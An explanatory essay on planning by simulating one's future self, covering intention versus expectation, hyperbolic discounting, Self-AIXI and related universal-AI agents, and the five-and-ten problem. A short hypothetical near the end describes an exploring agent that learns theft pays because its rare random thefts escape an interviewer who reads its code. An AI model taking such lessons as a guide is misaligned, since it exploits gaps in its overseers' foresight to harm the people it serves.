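# Planning by simulating one's own future behaviour, and what happens when the simulated self does not act as intended

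## What it means to simulate one's future self

Planning by simulating one's own future behaviour means deciding what to do now by imagining oneself in a later situation and predicting what one will do there. Most people do this when they set an alarm clock. Someone with a train at eight imagines waking in a dark room after six hours of sleep, and picks a time that allows for being half-awake. *Addressing decision theory's simulation problem*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives the same example, in which the alarm time depends on an admittedly imperfect model of how sleepy "future me" will be. The essay proposes that people predict their later selves with the same mental processes they use to predict other people. On this view, someone setting an alarm treats their morning self as a separate person whose behaviour is uncertain and whose goals only partly match their own.

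According to *Self-projection and the brain* (2007), imagining the future, remembering the past and working out another person's point of view all seem to draw on one core brain network. This overlap gives some support, though fairly weak, to the idea that these tasks work in the same way. The paper calls the whole family of tasks "self-projection". The narrower sense that matters for planning is forecasting what one will do in a later situation by imagining oneself in it.

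The planner needs such a forecast because the best choice now often depends on a later choice she has not yet made. Suppose she can set the alarm for six, which leaves time for a run before the train, or for seven, which leaves time only for the train. If she will get up at six, the early alarm is better. If she will switch it off and doze, she gets an hour of broken sleep and no run, so seven is better. To choose between the alarms, she has to predict what she herself will do at six.

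Miyamoto, Rushworth and Shea, in *Imagining the future self through thought experiments*, describe a person who is thinking of leaving a job to look for a better one. Quitting has an immediate value and also what they call a prospective value, which comes from decisions that will arise only once the person has quit. Wide variation in the quality of job offers does little harm to someone who can keep looking for a long time, but it harms someone whose rent is due soon and who may have to settle for a poor offer. So a person deciding whether to quit has to guess, among other things, how long she will actually hold out.

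### Intended, simulated and actual behaviour

Intended behaviour is what the agent plans to do at a later step, such as getting up at six. Simulated behaviour is what the imagined agent does at that step in the simulation. Actual behaviour is what the real agent does at six. People don't distinguish these in ordinary speech. For example, "I'll be up at six" can state a plan or a prediction, and the speaker may not have decided which.

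Psychologists have mostly studied the gap between intended and actual behaviour. Sheeran and Webb (2016) define behavioural intentions as instructions that people give themselves to perform particular actions. They say that pooled studies and "bitter personal experience" show that people do not always do what they intend. The US National Cancer Institute collects several other definitions from the research literature, including the amount of effort one is willing to put into a goal and a plan of behaviour that makes the goal attainable. None of these definitions requires a person to predict what she will do. She can earnestly instruct herself to get up, and be willing to try hard, but think she will probably stay in bed.

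Warshaw and Davis (1984), in *Disentangling behavioral intention (BI) and behavioral expectation (BE)*, distinguished what people intend to do from what they expect they will do. According to the paper's subtitle, expectation is the better predictor of behaviour. Some later researchers have found that questionnaire answers about intention and expectation seem to measure the same thing. People can also form an expectation without running a simulation. Someone who has slept through nine of her last ten early alarms can expect to sleep through the next one without picturing anything.

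Simulated behaviour can also change while actual behaviour stays the same, as in one experiment that Miyamoto and colleagues review. On each trial, participants chose between two tasks in which they had to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. In one task the reward depended on their skill, because the movement could be hard to make out. In the other the direction was obvious, but the reward came only with a certain probability, which the number of dots indicated. To choose well, participants had to forecast their own success and compare it with the odds on offer. The experimenters used magnetic pulses to disrupt the anterior lateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front and side of the brain. This changed how participants chose between the tasks but not how they judged the dots afterwards. Forecasting one's performance and performing therefore rest at least partly on different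 processes. The participants were forecasting their ability, not whether they would stick to a plan, so the result applies to the alarm clock only by analogy.

### Four ways to be right or wrong

At any step of a plan, the simulated self and the real self can each keep to the plan or depart from it, which gives four cases.

| | The real self keeps to the plan | The real self departs from the plan |
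|---|---|---|
| **The simulated self keeps to the plan** | Correct reassurance: she expects to get up, and does | Missed departure: she expects to get up, and stays in bed |
| **The simulated self departs from the plan** | False alarm: she expects to stay in bed, but would have got up | Correct warning: she expects to stay in bed, and would have |

The term "false alarm" comes from research on detection and does not refer to the alarm clock. After a missed departure, the planner has relied on a step that never happens, and she gets neither the run nor the sleep. After a false alarm, she gives up a run she would have taken, or takes precautions she did not need.

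When the simulated self departs from the plan, the simulation may be right or wrong, and the two cases call for opposite responses. If it is right, she should change the plan or her surroundings. She can set the alarm for seven, or she can put the clock across the room, where she cannot turn it off without getting out of bed. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* lists the second option among the little tricks people play on themselves. It is a simple commitment device, an arrangement made now that removes or penalises an option one would otherwise take later. If the simulation is wrong, she should keep the plan and correct the simulation. She may have been exhausted when she imagined the morning, and wrongly assumed she would feel the same way then.

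These two situations look identical from inside the simulation, because the planner can see which row of the table she is in but not which column. Waiting does not always help either. If she sets the alarm for seven, she sleeps through six o'clock and never learns whether she would have got up then. A departure she failed to foresee, however, is plain to her the next morning. A planner who gives up the early alarm whenever she foresees trouble will therefore collect plenty of evidence about the departures she failed to foresee and hardly any about those she wrongly predicted.

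Using a commitment device does not prove that an agent has simulated its future self. The psychiatrist George Ainslie points out that even pigeons and rats can learn to use devices whose only effect is to forestall their own later changes of preference. A pigeon could presumably learn this from the rewards that follow, without picturing its future self. Simulation gives an agent the chance to take the precaution before its first failure.

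### The parts of a simulation

Three terms from the theory of agents help describe such a simulation. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. "Get up when the alarm rings" and "after less than six hours of sleep, press snooze seven times in ten" are each part of a policy. A world model is an agent's representation of how its surroundings respond to actions, for example that the alarm rings at the set time and that the train leaves at eight even if the agent is late. A self-model is the agent's representation of how it will choose.

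*An informal definition of goals for embedded agents*, another LessWrong essay, places the self-model inside the agent's wider model of the world. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its beliefs have to cover itself too. The essay defines goals as events in the self-model that are likely, but only if the agent acts to make them happen. This makes a goal a kind of forecast, which fits badly with the woman who sincerely means to get up but expects not to. By that definition, it is hard to say that getting up is her goal at all. Her case is a good reason to distinguish intended behaviour from simulated behaviour.

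A rollout is one imagined run of events, built step by step. The planner starts with the alarm set for six. Her world model predicts the next situation, in which the clock is ringing, the room is cold and she has slept five and a half hours. Her self-model predicts that she will press snooze. The world model then moves time forward nine minutes, the clock rings again, and the self-model predicts her next action. This continues until she is either out running or asleep at a quarter past seven. Because a policy may give only probabilities, a second rollout from the same starting point can end differently, so a careful planner would want to know how often each ending occurs. The policy she assumes for every step after the present decision is called the continuation policy, and in this rollout it comes from her self-model.

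The planner could instead have stipulated that her imagined self gets up at six. People often imagine doing things they don't expect to do. *Addressing decision theory's simulation problem* gives the example of a cook who assigns almost no probability to putting a hand on the hot stove. The cook can still imagine it in detail, and the thought of the burn prompts the gloves and the care. The cook fixes the action in advance and asks only what would follow. To forecast her own behaviour, the planner has to leave the action open and let the imagined self choose. If she stipulates that her imagined self gets up at six, the simulation will always match the plan, so she can't use it to find out whether she would fail to follow the plan.

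### Preferences that reverse as the moment approaches

Someone who correctly forecasts what she will want must still decide whether to serve that preference or frustrate it. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), Schelling imagines booking a hotel room, knowing he will want to watch the late film on television. Normally he makes sure the room has a television. In the troublesome case, the same forecast leads him to ask for a room without one, and he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected, because "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences." His forecast is equally accurate in both cases, but he wants his later preference to govern only in the first. People usually do want this. Someone with no appetite after breakfast can still give a sensible answer about dinner, because she is happy to serve the appetite she will have by then.

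Economists call the troublesome case dynamic inconsistency: a predictable change of preference that makes the later self want to abandon the earlier self's plan. One well-known source of it is the way people and other animals discount the future, that is, give less weight to a reward the longer they have to wait for it. Under hyperbolic discounting the present value of a reward is

V = A / (1 + kD)

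where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay before it arrives, and k measures how steeply the agent discounts. Take k = 1 per day, and let the agent choose between ten units on a certain day and fifteen units a day later.

| Days until the ten units | Value of the ten | Value of the fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10/6 = 1.67 | 15/7 = 2.14 |
| 2 | 10/3 = 3.33 | 15/4 = 3.75 |
| 1 | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 |
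| 0 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 |

Five days before the ten units become available, the agent prefers the fifteen and plans to wait for them. With one day to go, she is indifferent. Once the ten units are available, she prefers them, by 10 to 7.5, and abandons the plan. She has learned nothing new and the rewards are the same size, but her preference reverses because of the shape of the formula. Five days ahead, the extra day of waiting raises the denominator only from six to seven. Once the ten units are available, it raises the denominator from one to two, which halves the value of the larger reward.

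Exponential discounting, which multiplies the value by the same fraction for each day of delay, never has this effect. With a fraction of one half, the ten units are worth 10 on the day itself and the fifteen are worth 7.5. Five days earlier, the values are 0.31 and 0.23, so the ten units are still preferred.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments suggesting that hyperbolic preference reversals are common in animals, including humans. Its example is a woman who always plans to save for retirement but, as each chance to save approaches, prefers to spend the money on another trivial indulgence. Simulating her future self could help her, but only if she values the options as she will when she has the money. In the numerical case, an agent who works out five days ahead what she will prefer at a delay of zero correctly predicts that she will depart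 from her plan. If she instead gives her simulated self today's preferences, 2.14 against 1.67, she wrongly predicts that she will wait for the fifteen. A correct prediction does not settle what she should do. Theorists distinguish between naive choice, which ignores the predicted departure, sophisticated choice, which plans around it, and resolute choice, which keeps to the plan because the agent has adopted it.

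A person can depart from a plan even if his preferences stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may go up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go up by one, yet he would rather stop near zero than end in agony with a fortune. Suppose he plans to stop at 50. When he gets there, he will prefer 51, just as he does today. If he checked only whether his preferences were about to change, he would find nothing wrong with the plan. He would find the problem if he simulated himself reaching 50 and choosing whether to continue.

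### Forecasting acts and forecasting feelings

People forecast many things about themselves besides their actions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "prospection" for all thinking about the future, including imagining specific events that one may live through. A person who imagines such an event may be predicting how it will feel or how she will act, and she can be right about one and wrong about the other.

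Schelling asks whether the self who sets the alarm fully appreciates the discomfort of getting out of bed. He answers yes, but adds that he is not in bed as he writes, and that nobody speaks for the self who might prefer to stay there. Even if he is right about the feeling, that doesn't settle whether he will get up. Someone can know exactly how cold the floor will be and still wrongly predict that she will get out of bed.

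People often predict how they will feel in order to predict what they will do. A planner imagines the cold, for example, to work out how she will respond to it. But a wrong prediction about a feeling does not always make the prediction about behaviour wrong. A runner may badly underestimate how miserable she will be at six and still get up, as she predicted. She may regret the early alarm, but the rest of her plan, the run and then the train, can go ahead as she pictured it.

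## How a model of one's own later choices enters the value of a plan

A forecast of one's own behaviour affects a decision by changing the value of the options available now. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has a standard way of writing this down. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of whatever follows:

Q(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [r + γV(h′)]

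Here h is the history so far, a is the action under consideration, and e is what the agent might observe next, including a reward r. The sum runs over every possible observation, and the world model supplies the probability of each one, P(e | h, a). The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The longer history h′ is h with a and e added to it, and its value depends on what the agent does next:

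V(h′) = Σ π(a′ | h′) × Q(h′, a′)

This sum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent at that point, and the continuation policy π gives the probability of each. If the planner replaces π with another policy, the value of the present action can change even though the world and the rewards stay the same.

Suppose someone can start a project or decline it. Starting has no value in itself. The project is worth 10 if her later self finishes it and 0 if she gives up. Declining is worth 4. We ignore discounting and write p for the probability, under her self-model, that she finishes.

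| Continuation policy | Chance of finishing | Value of starting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal: the later self always takes the best action | 1 | 10 | Start |
| Learned self-model: the later self acts as past evidence suggests | p | 10p | Start if p is above 0.4 |
| Random: the later self picks each action equally often | 0.5 | 5 | Start |

Assuming an optimal continuation gives the right value for a plan when the planner will in fact take the best action later. Suppose a project is worth 10 if finished and nothing if abandoned, and the alternative is worth 4. Someone who finishes three projects in ten gets an average of 3 from starting one. If she assumes she will finish, she overstates the value of starting by 7 and chooses the project, although the alternative would be better on average.

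Underconfidence can lead to a larger loss than overconfidence. Suppose she finishes nine times in ten but believes her probability of finishing is 0.3. She values the project at 3 and takes the alternative worth 4, when starting would have brought her 9 on average, so she loses 5. If she believed the probability was 0.5, she would still be badly wrong, but she would start the project and lose nothing. An error causes a loss only when her belief and the true probability are on opposite sides of 0.4, and the loss is then the difference between 4 and ten times the true probability. She can therefore lose at most 4 through overconfidence and at most 6 through underconfidence.

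The random continuation happens to lead the reliable finisher to the right decision, but not once the project has several stages. With three stages, all of which she must complete, random choices would finish the project one time in eight, so its estimated value is 1.25. She actually completes each stage with probability 0.9, so she finishes 73 per cent of the time and the project is worth about 7.3 to her. With nine stages, her chance of finishing falls to 39 per cent and even she should decline, although the estimated value under an optimal continuation is still 10.

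### Self-AIXI

The best-developed theory of planning with a learned self-model starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and searches all possible futures for the best course of action. It therefore values each action on the assumption that its later choices will be optimal. No computer could carry out this search. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues defined a variant called Self-AIXI, which replaces the search with a prediction of what the agent itself will do.

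Self-AIXI begins with a class of policies it might be following, each with a prior weight. Its self-model, ζ, is the weighted average of their predictions. After each action, the agent multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave the action, then divides by the probability ζ gave it. This shifts weight toward the policies that predicted the action well.

An agent might consider only two policies, one that finishes projects with probability 0.9 and one that finishes them with probability 0.3, and give them equal weight. Using this self-model, it estimates a 0.6 chance of finishing, so starting is worth 6. If the agent finishes its next project, the weight of the more reliable policy and the estimated chance of finishing both rise to 0.75. If it gives up, the weight falls to 0.125 and the estimate to 0.375. Starting is then worth 3.75, so the agent declines the next offer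 after a single failure.

Self-AIXI models its surroundings in the same way, using a second mixture, ξ, that averages over possible environments. It reweights these environments after each observation. To choose an action, it computes Q for every option, assuming that all later actions will be drawn from ζ and all later observations from ξ, and takes the option with the highest value. It predicts its later actions rather than searching for the best ones.

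When the time comes to act, however, the agent makes another one-step maximisation instead of drawing its action from ζ. When Self-AIXI can finish a project, it compares 10 with 0 and finishes with probability 1, although its self-model predicted 0.6. In general, the best available action is worth at least as much as the average over the actions that ζ predicts, so the agent tends to do a little better than it expected. The self-model learns from the better action once it is in the history, so the next decision uses a forecast of a slightly better agent. In the two-policy example, the forecast rises from 0.6 to 0.75 to 0.84 as the agent finishes successive projects, but it can never exceed 0.9 because neither policy finishes more often than that.

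Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. More exactly, the value of optimal play in the mixture environment ξ minus the value of what Self-AIXI will do tends to zero, on average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in its true environment. The proof requires some strong assumptions. The environment class must contain the true environment, and the policy class must contain Self-AIXI's own policy. The two-policy class above does not meet the second condition, because Self-AIXI always finishes. Such conditions are called "grain of truth" conditions, meaning that the agent must give the truth some positive weight from the start.

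A further assumption concerns actions the agent does not take. The shortfall at any point is the gap between the value of optimal play and the value of what the agent will actually do. On average, the largest shortfall that any action would lead to must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall on the agent's own path, or about 1.11 times when γ is 0.9. Catt and colleagues call a policy that meets this condition "sensible off-policy". They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets it except in some exotic cases.

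To see why the proof needs something of this sort, suppose the agent receives a new project offer every week. It gives weight 0.2 to the hypothesis that it always finishes and 0.8 to the hypothesis that it finishes one time in ten. It therefore forecasts a 0.28 chance of finishing, values starting at 2.8, and declines. It would finish if it started, but it never finds this out, like the woman who sets her alarm for seven. It keeps losing 6 a week, even though its self-model may predict each refusal perfectly.

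### Making the assumptions hold

Putting Self-AIXI's own policy into the policy class is difficult because that policy depends on ζ, and ζ depends on which policies are in the class. Adding Self-AIXI's current policy changes ζ, which may change what Self-AIXI does. If it does, the class contains a policy that the agent no longer follows. Catt and colleagues left open which interesting classes, if any, avoid this circularity.

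Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct a class that does. They use a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A typical question is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly one half, in which case it may answer at random.

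The oracle may answer at random only when the probability in question is exactly one half, and this exception prevents a contradiction. A program could ask the oracle whether it will probably output 1 and then do the opposite, which would make any fixed answer wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the coin toss is allowed. An agent can likewise consult the oracle about its own future choices without making the answer false.

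Wyeth and colleagues show that a program with such an oracle can compute a version of Self-AIXI that may randomise between equally good actions. Some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", meaning that an ordinary program can get ever closer to their answers but cannot compute how close it has come. The result shows that an agent can, without contradiction, give some probability to the true description of itself, but it does not help the agent that turns down a project every week. Wyeth and colleagues say only that the sensible off-policy condition is technical and slightly unnatural, and that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

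Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the condition by making the agent explore. Their version of Self-AIXI usually takes the action with the highest value, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random. In the weekly example, a random choice will sooner or later make the agent start a project. When it then finishes, the weight on "always finishes" jumps from 0.2 to 0.71, and the value of starting rises from 2.8 to about 7.4. From then on the agent starts projects deliberately. (An exploring agent also gives up at random now and then, which these figures ignore.)

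The general proof extends the same idea to longer detours. If there are two actions and τ is 0.1, the agent takes each of them with probability at least 0.05 at every step, so it follows any particular sequence of three actions with probability at least 1 in 8,000. These short detours are therefore part of the agent's real future, and a self-model that comes to predict that future accurately must become accurate about them too. Very long detours matter little because rewards that far ahead are heavily discounted. The agent ends up within some margin of optimal performance, and the margin depends on τ because the random actions never stop. The agent still needs a grain of truth about itself. Exploration is also a poor remedy where mistakes are permanent. Catt and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents which meet certain stronger standards of long-run optimality are certain to die.

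Kim and Lee mainly study an agent they call AIQI, which has no separate self-model or world model. It learns from its own history how much reward tends to follow an action in a given situation, and picks the action with the highest predicted total reward. These predictions already reflect its habits, because its own later actions helped produce the rewards it learned from. Similarly, a person might know that projects like this one usually earn her about 6 without ever asking how often she finishes them.

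The accuracy of such a forecast depends on whose behaviour it was learned from. Kim and Lee show that if AIQI learns from a history that a different policy produced, it may choose the actions that would be best if that other policy were to continue. Someone who learned what projects pay by watching a diligent colleague would make the same mistake, choosing a first step that suits her colleague's later behaviour rather than her own. Some writers call this mismatch between forecasting and acting predictor-policy incoherence.

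### One model of the agent and its world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Its actions change the weights on policies, and its observations change the weights on environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a single mixture of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent updates one set of weights after every action and every observation. The mixture's probabilities for the next action serve as its self-model, and those for the next observation serve as its world model.

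As a result, the agent can learn about the world from its own actions and about itself from what it observes. Suppose a project has two halves, one for the agent and one for a colleague with the same training. In one possible universe the training was good, and each of them finishes with probability 0.9. In the other it was poor, and each finishes with probability 0.3. If the agent gives the two universes equal weight, it puts the colleague's chance of finishing at 0.6. If the agent then finishes its own half, the weight on good training rises to 0.75, and the forecast for the colleague also rises to 0.75. If the agent gives up, the forecast for the colleague falls to 0.375. With separate mixtures like those of Self-AIXI, the forecast would stay at 0.6 in both cases. Similarly, an agent that sees the colleague finish becomes more confident that it will finish its own half.

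Meulemans and colleagues argue that such links are common. Several AI systems may be copies of one base model, organisms share genes, and separate agents can find similar solutions to the same task. The links also follow from giving more weight to simpler hypotheses. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the description applies to both.

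Few people would object to predicting a colleague from one's own past behaviour, but using that link to choose an action is more controversial. Before doing its half, the agent can calculate that the colleague's chance of finishing is 0.75 if the agent finishes and 0.375 if the agent gives up. Under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action partly by what it would reveal, that difference is a reason to finish. Under causal decision theory, only the action's effects matter, so if the colleague is working in another building and will never hear of the agent's choice, the causal theorist puts the chance at 0.6 either way.

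Meulemans and colleagues favour the evidential view. Their standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An evidential agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. They favour this view because it allows cooperation that causal agents cannot achieve, and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily separate causes from correlations. These are good reasons to study evidential agents, but they do not refute the causal theorist, who can agree that two evidential copies would end up better off and still deny that either copy's choice affects the other.

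Self-AIXI raises a smaller version of the same question, which is whether an agent considering a project should treat starting it as evidence about which policy it follows. Suppose a policy that finishes with probability 0.9 starts 80 per cent of the projects on offer, while a policy that finishes with probability 0.3 starts 20 per cent. If the agent initially gives the two policies equal weight, its forecast probability of finishing is 0.6 if it ignores the evidence and 0.78 if it counts it. One equation in the original paper omits this evidence. Wyeth and colleagues consider this a mistake because it conflicts with the rest of the paper, and their own definition counts the evidence. Counting it can also cause an agent to choose badly. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent takes the smaller of two sums because of a prediction about its own choice.

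An agent considering an action needs a forecast of what would follow. A joint mixture that gives the action zero probability provides no forecast, because a conditional probability is undefined when its condition has zero probability. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", which means the agent must give every action a nonzero probability in every situation. The mixture meets this requirement if it includes one universe that behaves completely at random.

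### Foreseeing one's own improvement

A self-model can predict that the agent will act better than it has in the past. Suppose someone finished one project out of five in spring, two out of five in summer and three out of five in autumn. If she assumes her rate of finishing is fixed, she forecasts six out of fifteen, or 0.4, and has no reason to prefer starting a project to declining it. If she sees that she is improving, she may expect to finish four out of five in winter, which makes starting worth 8.

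Self-AIXI can make the second kind of forecast if its policy class is rich enough. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, its history contains the results of successive improvements, and the self-model can recognise and extend the pattern. One of its hypotheses might be "this agent takes the action with the highest predicted value". Once that hypothesis has gained enough weight, the agent can apply it in situations it has never met. An agent that has finished a hundred essays because finishing brought more reward can expect to finish its first report for the same reason. The universes in the joint model allow the same foresight, since each describes how the agent learns as well as how it acts now.

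If the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, its predictions converge on the truth even when the agent and its surroundings keep changing. How quickly they converge depends on the true universe's initial weight. Three seasons of results could reflect steady improvement or a run of easy projects, so someone who extends the trend too soon may start a project she will drop.

Foresight of this kind matters only if the agent uses its self-model as the continuation. The ideal agent that Meulemans and colleagues define instead uses what the project example called an optimal continuation. It keeps the joint model's predictions of what it will observe, but replaces the predictions of its own later actions with the best policy it can find. Meulemans and colleagues also describe more practical agents that learn a policy instead of planning everything in full.

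### Learned self-models in working agents

Catt and colleagues compared a simplified Self-AIXI with a simplified AIXI on five small tasks. Both agents learned a world model and ran 500 simulations before each decision. The simplified AIXI chose its simulated later actions at random once a simulation reached the rollout stage, while the simplified Self-AIXI used a self-model learned from its past actions. The figures are average rewards per step over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps.

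| Task | Random continuation | Learned self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

The self-model made a clear difference in the maze, tiger and grid tasks but no significant difference in the two easier games. The evidence is modest because each agent had only one run on each task. The agent with random rollouts can also reach optimal performance with more data and computing time, so the self-model helps by getting an agent there sooner.

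When there are too many possible actions to simulate them all, a planner can also use a self-model to simulate only those it might plausibly take. Yoo, de la Torre and Yang (2023), in *Dual policy as self-model for planning*, built such an agent for a simulated box where it had to reach a goal without being caught by a predator. The agent could move in any direction, so it could not try every action.

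The agent had three neural networks: an ordinary policy that learned to choose rewarding actions, a world model, and a self-model that learned to predict what the agent had actually done in each situation. To plan, the agent drew four possible first moves from the self-model. It then simulated a few steps after each one, with the self-model choosing every later move, and compared the rewards. Yoo and colleagues compared this agent with one that used its ordinary policy as its self-model and with one that did not plan. The figures give the percentage of test episodes in which each agent reached the goal.

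| Width of the box | No planning | Ordinary policy as self-model | Separate self-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 62.46 | 86.16 | 87.55 |
| 20 units | 27.52 | 56.36 | 87.39 |
| 30 units | 7.74 | 18.33 | 49.32 |

Planning helped a great deal in the smallest box, but a separate self-model added almost nothing there. In the larger boxes, the separate self-model added about 31 percentage points. Yoo and colleagues attribute this gain to exploration, because the separate self-model generated more varied candidate moves and so gave the agent more varied experience. If they are right, the gain is little evidence that the agent forecast its own behaviour more accurately.

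Another of their experiments comes closer to that question. They gave the agents a reflex that took over whenever the predator came too near. In one version the reflex made the agent freeze, which was usually a bad move. The ordinary policy had learned to choose good moves and did not account for the reflex, so an agent that planned with it would simulate itself running away and then freeze, which is a missed departure. The separate self-model had learned from what the agent actually did, including freezing. The agent that planned with the self-model reached the goal in 80.73 per cent of episodes, against 72.35 per cent for the agent that planned with its ordinary policy.

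In the other version, the reflex made the agent flee, which helped it survive. Here, planning with the separate self-model instead of the ordinary policy lowered the agent's success rate from 97.83 to 92.60 per cent of episodes, and the agent died about three times as often. Yoo and colleagues had expected a benefit only from modelling the freezing reflex, because fleeing is close to what the ordinary policy would do. That would explain equal performance, but not why the agent with the separate self-model did worse.

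## When predicting one's own action interferes with choosing it

A self-model helps a planner by predicting her later choices, but it can interfere with her decision when it also predicts the choice she is making now. To decide well, she has to consider what would happen if she took each option. If she already knows which one she will take, taking any of the others is inconsistent with what she knows.

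Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program well enough to work out that it will take the five. To discover that this is a mistake, it must ask what it would get by taking the ten, and two standard ways of answering break down. In probability theory, the chance of an outcome given an action is

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action)

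If the agent is certain that it will not take the ten, both numbers on the right are zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. In elementary logic, "if A then B" is a material conditional, which is false only when A is true and B is false. So if the agent takes the five, "if I take the ten, I get ten dollars" and "if I take the ten, I get nothing" are both true.

This is the five-and-ten problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's survey of the difficulties facing embedded agents, uses it to show that an agent can prove that it should take the five instead of the ten, which is worse than getting stuck.

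### How an agent proves that five is better than ten

The proof depends on Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. Write □P for "the system can prove P". In words, if the system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. In symbols:

□(□P → P) → □P

The part in brackets looks harmless, since it only expresses confidence that a proof of P would not mislead. But by Löb's theorem a consistent system can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway. (The same fact makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that reasons as it does, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.)

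The agent in *Embedded Agency* chooses between $5 and $10 and receives whichever it takes. It first spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form "if the agent takes the five it gets x dollars, and if it takes the ten it gets y dollars", where x is larger than y. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This design seems sensible, because the agent gives up the ten only if it has proved that the five is better.

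Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets five dollars, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The agent searches long enough to find it. P has the right form, with x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent takes the five.
3. The universe pays five dollars, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
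5. Both halves hold, so P is true. A proof of P would therefore make P true: □P → P.
6. The agent and the universe are both short programs, and the formal system can go through steps 1 to 5 itself. So it proves that □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Every statement the agent proves is true, but it mistakenly treats a material conditional as information about what it would have received if it had chosen differently. Thinking longer does not help, because the agent needs a long search to find the proof. If it stopped searching early enough, it would take the ten.

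A spurious proof can also mislead an agent whose design does not make five the response to a proof and ten the default. Demski and Garrabrant consider a fairer agent, which accepts any proof about what the two actions pay, starting with the shortest, and takes whichever bill the proof shows to pay more. In the simple universe this agent takes the ten, because it can very quickly prove that five pays five and ten pays ten. But if the universe computes the same payment by a long, roundabout calculation, the proof of the true payoffs must follow that calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it and stay short. The agent may therefore find the spurious proof first.

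People do not seem to get into this position. Someone who knows she will take the ten may find it absurd to imagine taking the five, but she still sees that taking it would leave her with less money. The formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the better option, and then acts on that prediction.

### Adding uncertainty and exploration

An obvious fix is the "grain of uncertainty" that Meulemans and colleagues require, in which the agent gives every action some small probability because its hardware might fail. This makes every conditional probability defined, but the resulting answers may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. When it asks what would follow from going right, it pictures itself malfunctioning and the other harm that might result, so it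 goes left without having learned anything about the right-hand path. Uncertainty also doesn't rule out the spurious proof, since an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case.

A better fix is random exploration of the kind Kim and Lee use, often called epsilon-exploration. An agent that habitually takes the five will then sometimes take the ten and learn what it pays. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it might treat the result as applying only to exploration and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is to have the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of which action it will take.

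Exploration works when a random act has the same consequences as a deliberate one. In Demski and Garrabrant's counterexample, an exploring agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its character or even its source code. Suppose the job pays 100 and there is something worth 20 to steal. An agent that steals only on rare random occasions still gets the job, because the interviewer cannot foresee the theft or dismisses it as a freak event. In the agent's records, honesty brings 100 and theft brings 120. If it then makes theft its normal behaviour, the interviewer sees this and rejects it, so it gets nothing. The records were accurate but misleading, because they covered only unpredictable theft. A person could make a similar mistake by concluding that promises do not matter after friends forgive one broken promise.

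### Separating the agent from its later choices

An agent could instead model its counterfactual self as somebody else, as a person setting an alarm may already do with her morning self. Someone who knows exactly which move a chess program will make can still ask what would follow from a different move. She might likewise predict her own action and still ask what would follow if she acted differently.

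People probably do this, but if the agent has the full program of this "other" player and can deduce everything that follows from it, supposing a different move still contradicts what it knows. The method works only if the agent ignores some of that knowledge, and we still need a rule for what to ignore. Demski and Garrabrant note that the five-and-ten problem looks easy from outside because whoever describes it has already separated the agent from everything else. The agent has to make that separation from inside. If it treats its hypothetical self as a stranger, it may also ignore the fact that its present reasoning helps determine what that self does. This fact matters if copies or close predictors of the agent will respond to the same reasoning.

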